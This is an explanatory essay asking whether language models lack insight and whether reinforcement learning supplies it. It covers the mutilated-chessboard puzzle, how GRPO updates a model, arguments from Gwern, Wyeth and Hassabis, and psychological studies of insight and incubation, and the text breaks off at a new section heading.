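# Do large language models lack insight, and do reasoning models supply it?

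## What insight means and how reasoning models are trained

Insight is solving a problem by seeing it in a new way, often suddenly, rather than by working through the options in the old way. Psychologists have argued about it since the Gestalt school of the early twentieth century. People now have the same argument about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from vast amounts of text how a passage is likely to continue. These models solve hard problems in mathematics and programming, but people disagree about whether they ever do so by insight or only by recall and search. People also disagree about the contribution of reinforcement learning, the training that turned these models into "reasoning models".

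Educating Silicon's *System 3 thinking*, a blog post from the spring of 2025, expresses a typical doubt about whether reasoning models have insight. Its author found the models of that time remarkably good at chaining together obscure facts, but missed in them the "spark" of the best human solutions. The post compares them to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 largely by searching enormous numbers of positions. The author grants that people grind through problems too, but suggests that they also have another mode, called System 3. If insight needs a mechanism that models lack, more of the same training may never produce it, but it may arrive as models improve if it is ordinary thinking carried further.

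### The chessboard and the dominoes

In 1946, the philosopher Max Black posed a puzzle that shows the difference between the two ways of working. A chessboard has 64 squares, and cutting off two diagonally opposite corners leaves 62. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, cover what remains?

The numbers match, since 31 dominoes cover 62 squares, so most people start laying dominoes. An attempt can go well until the end, when two squares remain that do not touch. The solver lifts the last few dominoes, tries again and ends up with two such squares somewhere else. Each failure rules out one arrangement but leaves a huge number untested, and the solver can't tell whether the next will work.

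Now count colours. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour; suppose both are white. The board then has 32 black squares and 30 white ones. Neighbouring squares always differ in colour, so every domino covers one black square and one white. Thirty-one dominoes would need 31 white squares, and the board has only 30. No arrangement exists, and the solver knows this without having tried any. The count also explains the failures: after 30 dominoes the two squares left over are both black, and two black squares never share an edge. The argument works for any two missing squares of the same colour, wherever they lie. (If the missing squares differ in colour, a covering always exists, as the mathematician Ralph Gomory proved.)

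The solver succeeded by describing the problem in terms of totals of colours instead of positions of dominoes. Psychologists call such a change restructuring. Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2003) point out in *What makes an insight problem?* that most accounts of insight include it, but researchers agree on little else. Some define insight problems by how solving them feels, with no gradual sense of getting closer before the answer comes. Others define them by a change in the solver's concepts, and others by the underlying processes. The psychologist Robert Weisberg proposed a stricter test, which Chronicle and colleagues describe. A problem is a "pure" insight problem only if restructuring is the only way to solve it, and a "hybrid" if trial and error could also work. Of 24 problems that earlier researchers had treated as insight problems, he judged 15 pure, five hybrid and four not insight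 problems at all.

By that test the chessboard is presumably a hybrid, because a computer could in principle run through every arrangement. It even looks like the opposite of an insight problem. *Insight Problem Solving* (2012) contrasts insight problems with the "move problems" of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of the computational study of thought. Move problems come with a clearly defined representation, and so does the chessboard: an empty board, legal placements, and a full board as the goal. But that representation is a poor one for the question asked.

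Suddenness is a less dependable mark of insight than restructuring. *Surprise! Why Insightful Solution Is Pleasurable* reviews research in which chess players solved this puzzle faster than other people but reported less surprise and a less sudden solution. They probably think of the colours readily because they know the board well. So the strength of the "aha" depends partly on what the solver already knows. Nobody can take a machine's reports of feeling at face value, so restructuring is also the better sign to look for in a machine, because a change of representation can at least leave a trace in the written solution.

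In 1964 John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed the puzzle as a hard test for programs that prove theorems. In the version he stated in formal logic, resolution, a standard method of mechanical proof, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the board. Paulson (1996) later verified the colour proof with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical arguments. The formal proof was short, and he called the exercise "an object lesson in choosing a good formalization". But Paulson chose the formalization himself, so Isabelle only checked an insight that a person had supplied.

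### Three kinds of creativity

Restructuring a textbook puzzle is a different achievement from restructuring a science, and the work of the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden helps describe the difference. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable. An idea may be novel only to the person who has it, or novel in history. Someone who works out the colour argument unaided today is creative in the personal sense, even though the proof was published decades ago.

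She distinguishes three ways of reaching a new idea:

- Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. William Harvey did this when he described the heart as a pump.
- Exploratory creativity works within an established style of thought, which Boden calls a conceptual space, and finds things that its rules already allowed. A poet who writes a new limerick is exploring, and so is a chemist who identifies another molecule of a known type.
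- Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space. Chemists who took organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms could not have arrived at the structure of benzene. Friedrich Kekulé closed the string into a ring, and a whole field of chemistry opened up.

Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, compares exploration to turning off the motorway onto a small road. The road may lead to a village the driver had never noticed, but the village was already on the map, whereas transformation changes the map itself. She concedes that the distinction isn't sharp, because even a trivial rule change allows something that was impossible before, and someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or deep.

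Critics of language models tend to draw the line at this blurry boundary. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that systems built on language models can combine and explore, but deny that they can transform. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in simplified expressions and generalising it, but they class even this as extrapolation from known examples. They argue that a model chooses each step by predicting what is likely to come next, based on human writing, and so stays inside the space that the writing defines. They allow one exception, for a model that further training has pushed away from those human patterns, and how much this exception covers depends on what the training does.

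### Base models, sampling and chains of thought

A base model is a language model that has been trained to predict text but has not yet had reinforcement learning on problems. Its input and output are made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers used to compute these probabilities, so that the tokens in real text become more probable. The model gives nearly all the probability to "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but spreads it over many possible tokens after the first line of a proof.

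To produce an answer, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This is sampling. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

A model can give different answers to the same question, so it has a success rate on a problem rather than being simply able or unable to solve it. Suppose a solution needs two unusual steps, each of which the model takes one time in 20, and the model gets everything else right. It then finds the solution about once in 400 attempts. Someone who asks once will almost certainly conclude that the model can't solve the problem, but sampling 1,000 answers gives a 92% chance of at least one success. Researchers therefore often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is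 correct.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its final answer. It helps because everything the model has written becomes input for predicting the next token. A model that has written "each domino covers one black square and one white" can use that statement in later steps. Base models write chains of thought when the prompt encourages it, and sometimes without encouragement.

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI announced the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Both companies relied on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check.

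### One update of RLVR, worked through

In training, the model samples several answers to a problem, say eight. A program called the verifier gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0. In mathematics, it compares the final answer with a known solution; in programming, it runs the code against tests. The training algorithm then changes the model's weights to make the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, and moves on to other problems. Because no person has to grade answers or demonstrate solutions, developers can run the procedure on a very large scale.

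How hard should the algorithm push each answer up or down? Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares every answer with the rest of its group. It is the algorithm behind most of the models in a much-discussed study by researchers at Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The size and direction of the push is the "advantage":

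advantage = (reward − group mean) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of the eight answers are correct. The rewards are then two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for each correct answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. These average 0.1875, and the square root of that average is the standard deviation, about 0.433. A correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and a wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The two large upward pushes balance the six small downward ones.

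The same calculation for other groups of eight shows how the rule treats rare successes:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Group mean | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none to penalise |

In the table, a correct answer gets the largest advantage when every other attempt is wrong. The advantage is the same for every token in an answer, so the detours in a successful attempt are reinforced as much as the decisive step, and only repetition over many samples separates them. The algorithm also limits how much credit a token can earn in each round for becoming more probable. With a limit of 20%, a common choice, a token that started at a probability of 0.10 earns no further credit for rising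 past 0.12. Some developers add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting far from where it started.

The verifier usually checks only the final answer, so a model that guesses "no" when asked whether 31 dominoes can cover the cut chessboard earns the same reward as a model that counts colours. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that lucky guesses can occur in mathematics, and they read some of the chains of thought by hand to check whether the reasoning was sound. Code is harder to get right by luck because it has to pass every test.

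### When every answer is wrong

If none of the eight answers is correct, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the group has no effect on the weights. (The standard deviation is also 0, so in practice programs add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) A group of eight correct answers has no effect either, but in that case the model can already solve the problem.

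The dispute over reinforcement learning centers on groups with no correct answer. RLVR trains a model on its own samples, so the model has to sample a solution before the algorithm can make it more probable. Suppose a model finds the solution to a problem once in 1,000 attempts. More than 99% of its groups of eight will give no signal, but about one group in 125 should contain a success, which gets the push of +2.65. With enough sampling, the rare solution can become routine, but a solution that the model never samples gets no push, however long it trains on that problem.

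This doesn't settle the matter, because a model uses the same weights for every problem. Training on easier puzzles where counting colours or checking parity helps might make such steps more likely on a hard puzzle too, until the model begins to produce correct answers that the algorithm can reward. The formula allows this but doesn't guarantee it. Yue and colleagues framed their study around these possibilities, asking whether RLVR gives a model new reasoning abilities or draws on patterns that the base model already has.

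Whether a model lacks an ability is a separate question from whether reinforcement learning adds it, though people often argue as if answering one settled the other. Reasoning models could have insight even if RLVR adds nothing, because the base model might have learned the relevant moves from human text but rarely used them. If RLVR does add abilities, they might not include insight and might just be longer, more careful versions of the grinding that the critics describe. An ability that the base model lacks and RLVR fails to supply could still come from elsewhere, such as distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written solutions.

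## The case that a separate kind of thinking is missing

Many people who say that models lack insight think this lack predates reinforcement learning and comes from how developers build and run language models, so more practice on problems won't fix it. This is the special-process view, which holds that insight is a distinct kind of thinking, in people and by extension in machines. Its defenders disagree about what models are missing.

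### System 3

Educating Silicon starts from two modes of thought that psychologists distinguish. System 1 is quick association, as when someone suggests a hike and you go to get your boots. System 2 is conscious step-by-step thinking, as in long division or planning a holiday. Educating Silicon argues that language models were already excellent at System 1 by 2025, arguably better than people, and that reasoning models such as o1 had added System 2 by writing chains of thought.

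System 3 is at work when someone struggles with a problem for hours or days, leaves it, and finds the answer while doing something else, such as walking the dog. The solver isn't aware of the process that produced the answer, so she can't retrace it as she could the steps of a long division. Psychologists call the benefit of such a break incubation, and they disagree about its causes. The essay's evidence for System 3 is mostly introspection, with a passing reference to brain imaging, and its author isn't certain that every adult has System 3.

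The essay's comparison with Deep Blue also counts against the special-process view, because Deep Blue won without thinking the way people do. A machine that lacks a human way of thinking can still do a task if it can search far enough, so the comparison supports the view only for problems where it can't. The essay limits its claim in roughly this way and suggests that models may need System 3 to match people on the hardest problems.

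The simplest possibility is that System 3 in a machine would be a longer search. The brain might run an ordinary chain of thought in the background, with the result becoming conscious only when it finds something. In that case, models need only longer and better chains. The author expects a lot from those but doubts that they will deliver everything.

Another candidate is reasoning in internal representations. Before a model picks its next token, it computes long lists of numbers that carry far more detail than the token. A model that passed those numbers along without turning them into words might keep half-formed ideas that no word fits. The author doubts that this is the key, for a reason borrowed from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Choosing a token is like converting an analogue signal to a digital one. The conversion loses information, but it also removes small errors that would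 otherwise build up, as hiss does in repeated copies of a cassette. System 3 works over long stretches of thought, where those errors may do more harm than the lost nuance.

The author also considers whether "aha" moments come from an undiscovered mechanism, but thinks this unlikely because evolution would have trouble producing an entirely separate system that people hardly ever use. These moments are more likely a rare consequence of something the brain does all the time.

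The author favours the answer that models, unlike brains, don't learn all the time. A person's brain keeps changing while she works on a problem, whereas developers train a model once and then freeze its weights. A frozen model can reread its own chain of thought, but its weights stay the same. Test-time training would update them while the model works on a particular problem. The author compares an "aha" moment to grokking, in which a network in training suddenly begins to get new examples right long after it has memorised the ones it was trained on. If the two are the same thing, a frozen model can't have "aha" moments however long it thinks.

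The analogy is loose, because grokking takes many passes through many examples and a person stuck on a problem has only that problem. Some researchers get around this with a program that generates variants of the problem, trains the model on them by reinforcement learning, has it answer the original, and then restores the old weights.

Test-time training is awkward to deploy, as the author admits. Training requires a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and companies often serve their models on hardware that isn't designed for this. A model that keeps learning may also lose old skills, and safety tests of a fixed release would no longer apply to the model people are using. Training a temporary copy and discarding it after the answer avoids most of these problems, but it still takes a lot of computation.

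### Daydreaming

In *LLM Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern takes up a question from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked why no model had come up with a major unexpected insight, even though models contain more knowledge than any person and tens of millions of people have used them seriously.

Gwern's first explanation is again that the model's weights are frozen. He compares a model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new lasting memories, and says he knows of no such person who produced a major novelty. He thinks this might be a sufficient explanation, but he adds another, that people never stop thinking, while a language model does nothing between requests. A forgotten word, a worry about the stove or a pun comes to mind when people are doing something else or nothing at all. Neuroscientists associate such moments with the default mode network, a set of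 brain regions that becomes active when a person isn't concentrating on anything. Gwern has noticed that these thoughts stop when he works intensely and surge when he takes a break.

He doesn't claim to know how the brain does this. To show what an answer could look like, he proposes a loop that would run in the background without any request from a user:

1. A program draws two items at random from a store of facts.
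2. A model looks for a link between them that isn't obvious. The prompt asks, for example, whether the two are abstractly alike, whether they solve the same problem in different fields, and whether there is a revealing contradiction between them.
3. A second model acts as critic and scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program stores the ideas that survive, so that later draws can combine them with others. It may also train the model on them.

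Some arithmetic shows why the loop might never run out of new ideas and why it would need so much computation. A store of 10,000 facts contains about 50 million pairs. If one pair in 10,000 leads to a good idea, the loop has to try about 10,000 pairs to find each one. But every idea it stores can be paired with the 10,000 items already there, and at the same hit rate one of those new pairs should lead to a good idea too. Gwern appeals to a more careful version of this reasoning by the economist Charles Jones, whose model of innovation allows a steady stream of new ideas even though people find the easy ones first.

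Gwern also relies on the idea that judging is easier than inventing, as laughing at a pun is easier than making one. But the critic has to be very accurate. At the hit rate above, a critic that wrongly passes 1% of the bad ideas would let about 100 of them into the store for every good one. Gwern recognizes this danger and asks whether outside reviewers should check ideas before the program saves them.

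Using the human brain as a guide, he guesses that daydreaming might make a model up to 20 times as expensive to use, and that a good system might cost 100 times as much per task as the model alone. He derives neither figure in detail. Few users would pay 20 times as much for an occasional insight, so he expects only researchers, heavy users and autonomous agents to pay this "daydreaming tax". AI companies might also pay it to produce training data for smaller, cheaper models. Competitors would find it hard to copy the results by questioning those models, because they wouldn't know what to ask.

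This makes what is missing seem more ordinary. Models can already retrieve, generate and evaluate, which is all the loop requires, but nothing makes them do so without a prompt. In Boden's terms, the loop is combinational by design. It could change the rules of a field only if one of its combinations happened to do so and the critic recognised it.

### Wyeth's challenge

In *My model of what is going on with LLMs* (February 2025), the researcher Cole Wyeth flatly claimed that models "have never done anything important". He said they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about, written nothing that people would want to read in ten years, and made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any science. Abram Demski, who works on AI safety, quoted the claim in a follow-up post and asked readers for counterexamples.

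Demski himself knew of one, but only as a rumour. A chemist couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work and found no help online. A language model offered a plausible explanation of the failure and suggested a different setup, which worked. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed the model had got it from the internet, but when he searched again, knowing what to look for, he found nothing. Demski concluded only that the number of novel insights is more than zero. Wyeth later answered that models may suggest a great many ideas and people pass on only the ones that worked. Many such stories would convince him, but one could be luck.

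Readers proposed other cases, including DeepMind's FunSearch, which in 2023 used a language model to write millions of programs. A few of these programs built a set of 512 points with a property that interested mathematicians. An objector replied that the model was only one part of a larger search system. That objection matters to anyone who holds the special-process view, because Deep Blue would also have worked by generating millions of candidates and checking them all.

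A paper by the mathematicians Ghrist, Gould and Lopez led to a better argument. Models had contributed an interesting conjecture and a cleaner proof than the humans' own, along with many wrong proofs. Wyeth was unimpressed because people had proved the result first and it might not have been new. But one commenter pointed out that human mathematicians also think up half-baked generalisations and discard most of them. If a model does the first part and a person does the second, they have had the insight together. People who give the human all the credit until a model can do the whole job alone will then see a sudden jump, although models will have had much of the ability before.

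Wyeth said he would change his mind if a language model proved any open mathematical conjecture that nobody had constructed for the purpose.

Another exchange was about whether training could gradually close the gap. In the proposed scenario, a developer trains a model on open mathematical problems and a program checks its proofs. The model fails at nearly all of them until it learns to try simpler cases and related questions. Some of its partial results are new, so it has learned to pose problems as well as solve them, and with more training it might become a full researcher. Wyeth objected that this treats insight as a sum of small amounts of progress, which in general it isn't. A million failed attempts at the cut chessboard don't produce the colour argument. Another critic added that usefulness doesn't make an ability possible, since evolution hasn't produced telepathy even though it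 would be very useful in social life.

Wyeth's objection works only if conceptual steps can't be broken into smaller ones. The colour argument may be a poor example of such a step, since counting squares by colour is a short step for someone who has already counted them.

### New questions and new theories

In *The Einstein AI model*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf thinks that models are bad at asking questions, even when they answer them well. Wolf had been a straight-A student who could predict exam questions, and he was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher who struggled to question what he had learned. He thinks developers are building the same kind of student. The hardest tests for models use questions with definite answers that somebody already knows, whereas Copernicus contradicted nearly everything he could have read. Wolf wants tests of whether a model challenges its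 training data or asks a question that opens a new line of research. His complaint applies well to RLVR, because a model that rejects the question earns no reward. But his evidence is his own schooling and a few famous scientific revolutions. It shows little about how often questioning the consensus leads to a discovery, and a model that doubted every textbook would be wrong nearly every time.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, holds a milder version of this view. In a January 2026 interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, he thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of people, would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, perhaps in continual learning, memory or long-term planning. He was sure that large models would be a key component of AGI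 and rejected the view that they are a dead end. In February he told an audience in New Delhi that finding the right question is "much harder" than solving a conjecture, according to Sharma's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* reports that he also proposed an "Einstein test", in which a system is trained only on what people knew by 1911 to see whether it comes up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

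Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses the same theory for a more detailed argument in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He takes three kinds of inference from the philosopher Charles Peirce. Deduction works out what follows from given premises. Induction finds a general rule in many observations. Abduction invents a hypothesis to explain something surprising. Zahavy accepts that models can do the first two, but argues that neither could have produced general relativity. Induction needs data that the old theory fails to fit, and Newton's theory fitted almost everything. Its one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system trained to reduce its errors would have had almost none left to reduce. Deduction couldn't supply the new theory's starting assumptions, because it has to start from assumptions already given.

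According to Zahavy, Einstein got the key assumption by imagining what a falling person would feel. Someone falling from a roof feels no gravity, and someone in a rocket accelerating through empty space feels pressed to the floor as if by gravity. Einstein concluded that the effects of gravity and acceleration were the same, which is the equivalence principle. Zahavy thinks a model that already had Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. But a language model has only text, so he proposes to give it a world model, a simulation that follows physical laws and lets the system act in it. Even if Einstein needed bodily imagination to find the principle, that wouldn't show that a system without a body needs it too. Zahavy limits the proposal to physical science, and says that in mathematics the "experience" to be simulated may be abstract.

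His account also raises a problem for Hassabis's test. Einstein thought of the equivalence principle in 1907 and published it well before 1911. A system that had read everything up to 1911 would already have read the idea that Zahavy thinks it can't come up with.

### The argument in numbered premises

These writers differ on the details, but their arguments share a structure:

1. People reach some of their best ideas by a process other than step-by-step reasoning.
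2. That process needs a particular ingredient, such as learning during the work, thinking in the background or imagining physical situations.
3. Language models, as developers now build and run them, lack this ingredient.
4. Longer chains of thought, more samples and more reinforcement learning can't make up for the lack.
5. Models will therefore not have ideas of this kind until someone adds the ingredient.

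The first four premises are empirical and the fifth is the conclusion. Premises 1 and 2 are about people, so psychologists and neuroscientists would have to test them. Premise 3 was largely true of frozen weights in early 2026, when Hassabis still described deployed models that way, but it is disputable for physical imagination. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduces a test of whether models can infer hidden hypotheses that explain what they observe, so researchers can test Zahavy's claim about abduction.

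The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Deep Blue is a reason to doubt it, since a machine can get the same result as a person by a different method. The main evidence for the premise was Patel and Wyeth's starting observation that models contained so much knowledge but had produced so few discoveries. A missing kind of thinking would explain that, but so would other things. In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke rejected the claim that models are structurally incapable of new ideas, because people also form theirs by recombining what they have read and experienced. He suggested that perhaps nobody had yet built the software to get good ideas out of a model.

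The argument also depends on which ideas count, a choice that experiments can't settle. Mathematical results can refute premise 4 if solving an open problem is enough, but they can't do so directly if the idea has to be a new question or theory.

### Predictions and the results of 2026

Wyeth's claim has fared worst. In May 2026 OpenAI announced, in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, a result on a problem that nobody had constructed as a test. Disproving a well-known conjecture surely meets any standard that proving one would. By then, Demski's thread had gathered further examples, including AI contributions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and one participant conceded that it was "becoming harder to say whether LLMs have discovered anything". In August, researchers at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, took it as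 given in *Q* (2026) that models could make novel discoveries in many domains and asked only how much faster discovery had become. None of this shows that Wyeth was wrong about the models of February 2025, but he had also drawn conclusions about the future. He commented on *AI 2027*, a group of forecasters' scenario of very rapid progress, that he expected it "to start not happening right away".

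Wolf predicted in 2025 that a model would soon produce at least one proof more elegant than the best mathematicians', and said that it wouldn't amount to a paradigm shift. He said the same of "move 37", which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A breakthrough in Einstein's class, he said, would be more like inventing Go, a comparison he repeated that June, as Fortune (2025) reported. He set this standard before the results of 2026, but it is so high that the mathematics of that year hardly tests his view. Some mathematicians draw a similar line but concede more about what models can do short of it. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes Litt, a mathematician who had bet against AI at three to one and by February expected to lose. He still thought models less original than the very best human mathematicians, but suggested that hardly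 anyone else matches them either.

Educating Silicon predicted that future models would use some form of test-time training, but did not expect developers to adopt continual learning wholesale any time soon. In early 2026, Hassabis told Kantrowitz that continual learning was still an unsolved problem, which supports the second prediction. It also creates a problem for the essay's larger argument, because if the models behind the new proofs had frozen weights, those proofs didn't require learning during use, even if other tasks might.

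Gwern's forecast is hard to check from outside, because he expected companies to spend heavily on daydreaming and keep the results to themselves. In a later essay he writes that researchers can regard intelligence as solved "to a considerable degree" by applying enough computation to a search over programs, though he still lists anomalies that this picture is too general to explain. Goedecke's view has changed more. In *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, he argues that models underrate themselves, and gives the example of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that didn't believe it could find a new attack on a standard encryption method. If he is right, a model may fail to discover something because it never seriously tries.

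In February, Hassabis put AGI five to eight years away. In a conversation published in June in Sina's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), after OpenAI's announcement, he named asking questions as the next hurdle for AI and said that long inputs were no substitute for memory and consolidation. According to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026), by August he expected AGI within two to three years but still proposed the Einstein test as a way to recognise it.

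Some readers took Zahavy's paper to mean that language models were a dead end. Later in 2026, he wrote on X that this was not his view, that colleagues had made "amazing discoveries" with such models, and that scaling up current systems alone might produce new inventions in physics. He had meant to ask what it would take to make Einstein's particular jump, and he was "sticking to" his position on that question.

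## The case that insight is ordinary thinking and models need only more of it

Many psychologists doubt the special-process view even in people. They think insight comes from ordinary recall, search and evaluation, however different it feels, which is called the business-as-usual view. Kiyokawa and Dienes, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving*, describe the dispute as one about awareness. On the special-process view, the work that solves an insight problem is implicit, so the solver can't observe it, whereas on the business-as-usual view it is the same work that solves any other problem.

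The psychology of insight matters more to people who say that models lack a special ingredient than to their opponents. Human insight is their only example of that ingredient, and they lose the example if human insight is ordinary thinking. Even if human insight is special, a model might still get the same results in another way, as Deep Blue did at chess.

### How close solvers feel to the answer

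Water lilies on a lake double in area every 24 hours and take 60 days to cover it. On which day do they cover half of it? The answer, day 59, is obvious to anyone who works backwards from the last day, but many people start calculating instead. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, used puzzles like this to test whether such answers come without warning. Every 15 seconds, subjects marked a line from "cold" to "hot" to show how close they felt to a solution. The marks should move gradually towards hot if people solve a problem step by step, and stay cold until the end if the answer comes suddenly.

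In one experiment, 19 people worked on insight puzzles and on multistep problems, such as moving a stack of discs from peg to peg. In another, 39 students worked on insight puzzles and school algebra. Warmth built up more on the multistep problems and the algebra than on the insight puzzles. To measure the difference, Metcalfe and Wiebe used a statistic called gamma. For the second experiment, it works like this. Take every pair made up of one algebra problem and one insight puzzle that the same student solved, and leave out ties:

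gamma = (pairs where algebra built up more − pairs where the puzzle did) / all these pairs

The average gamma was 0.35, so algebra showed the larger build-up in about two-thirds of the pairs, but the insight puzzle showed it in the other third. In the first experiment, the average gamma was 0.26.

The students were also poor at predicting which insight puzzles they would solve. Before starting, they ranked five insight puzzles and five algebra problems from most to least solvable. Their rankings predicted success fairly well for algebra (a gamma of 0.40) and hardly at all for insight puzzles (0.08). They expected to solve 59% of the insight puzzles but solved 34%. The puzzles did differ in difficulty, since the group's success rate on each one predicted an individual's results very well (0.77), but the students couldn't tell in advance which were harder.

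The choice of puzzles weakens these results. Metcalfe and Wiebe used puzzles that other authors had called insight problems, and felt free to drop any that earlier subjects had described as ones where you "grind out" the solution. That made a sudden rise in warmth more likely. They admitted that their criterion was not well defined and proposed to define insight by the pattern of warmth itself, but under that definition the pattern can't also be evidence about insight. *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (2016) avoided the problem by letting people classify their own solutions. In its experiment, 51 people watched 32 short videos of magic tricks and tried to work out how the magician did them. Solutions that people attributed to insight were more often correct, but warmth had not risen differently before them than before other solutions.

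Even a perfect split in the ratings would show only what people can notice about their own thinking. A search can make progress without the searcher feeling it. Metcalfe and Wiebe said only that the underlying processes were "perhaps" different.

### Brain activity just before the answer

Jung-Beeman, Bowden and colleagues (2004), in *Neural Activity When People Solve Verbal Problems with Insight*, compared brain activity for solutions that came with insight and solutions that didn't. They showed people three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and asked for a word that goes with all of them (here, "apple"). After each solution, people pressed a button to report whether it had come with insight. Because every puzzle was of the same type, a difference in brain activity couldn't come from comparing different kinds of problems, such as riddles and algebra.

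Thirteen people provided usable brain scans. They solved 59% of the puzzles and reported insight for a little over half of their solutions. A region near the front of the right temporal lobe was more active during insight solutions than during others. The difference was small, peaking at about 0.25% of the signal, but it appeared in 12 of the 13 people. This region helps people connect distantly related words when they read or listen. Another 19 people solved the puzzles while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity, which can be timed much more precisely this way. A burst of fast activity began over the same region about 0.3 seconds before they pressed the button to report an insight solution. A burst of slower activity over the back of the right hemisphere came before it. Jung-Beeman and his colleagues suggest that the brain was shutting out visual input so that a weak association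 could gain strength.

The results support a weaker claim than that insight is a separate mental mode. Jung-Beeman and colleagues say that all problem solving relies on a largely shared network, parts of which are more active for insight. A defender of the business-as-usual view can accept this, because recalling a distant association is still recall. Participants also decided for themselves which of their solutions counted as insight, after instructions that described it as sudden and obvious. The puzzles took about ten seconds each, so we can't learn much from them about ideas that come after days of being stuck.

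The scans also don't show that the active region caused the solutions. Researchers have tested this by applying weak electric currents to the brain, and the results are mixed. *Illumination Onset*, a theoretical paper, cites one experiment in which stimulation over the right temporal cortex increased the number of verbal insight solutions, and others in which stimulating both sides helped people with visual puzzles. But *Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of the right anterior temporal lobe* reports that a different form of stimulation had no significant effect on verbal insight.

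### What a break does

The best-known evidence for unconscious work is incubation, the benefit of leaving a problem for a while. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined 117 studies and found that a break improved performance modestly, by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person who took a break did better than about 62% of those who didn't. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, used 195 measurements from 52 studies and put the effect at 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.53). In Sio and Ormerod's analysis, breaks helped less with insight problems than with open-ended tasks, such as thinking of many uses for an object.

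The average effect does not show why breaks help. The solver might work on the problem unconsciously, recover from fatigue, or forget a wrong approach and start over.

Recovery from fatigue can't fully explain why breaks help. Sio and Ormerod found that people solving verbal insight problems gained more from a break spent on an easy task than from one spent doing nothing. If breaks helped only by relieving fatigue, doing nothing should have helped more.

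Forgetting is harder to separate from unconscious work. Breaks helped more when people had spent longer on the problem beforehand. This fits both explanations, because these people had gathered more material to work on unconsciously and had also had more time to become attached to a bad approach that a break could help them forget. Sio and Ormerod found that a demanding task during the break reduced the benefit. This counts somewhat against forgetting, because a demanding task ought to distract people at least as well as an easy one. But people with an easy task can also keep thinking about the problem deliberately, which could explain the greater benefit without any unconscious work. And Liu and colleagues found that the effect was about the same whatever the mental load.

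A better test starts the break as soon as people have read the problem, before they get tired or stuck. Psychologists have reported benefits from such immediate breaks too, but they still have to rule out deliberate thinking during the break.

Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) describe several experiments that test for unconscious influence more directly, using hidden hints. In a puzzle devised by the psychologist Norman Maier, people found the solution shortly after a hint that they claimed not to have noticed. In some later experiments, hints that people couldn't consciously see raised success as much as fivefold. Information can therefore influence a solver who is unaware of it. But the experimenters supplied that information, so the results don't show that the unconscious mind can work out an answer by itself.

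If breaks help mainly because people forget their failed attempts, language models don't need a special process to get the same benefit. A program can delete a failed attempt and have the model start again with no trace of it. Models would lack something people have only if breaks help because people keep working on the problem unconsciously.

### Nine dots and four lines

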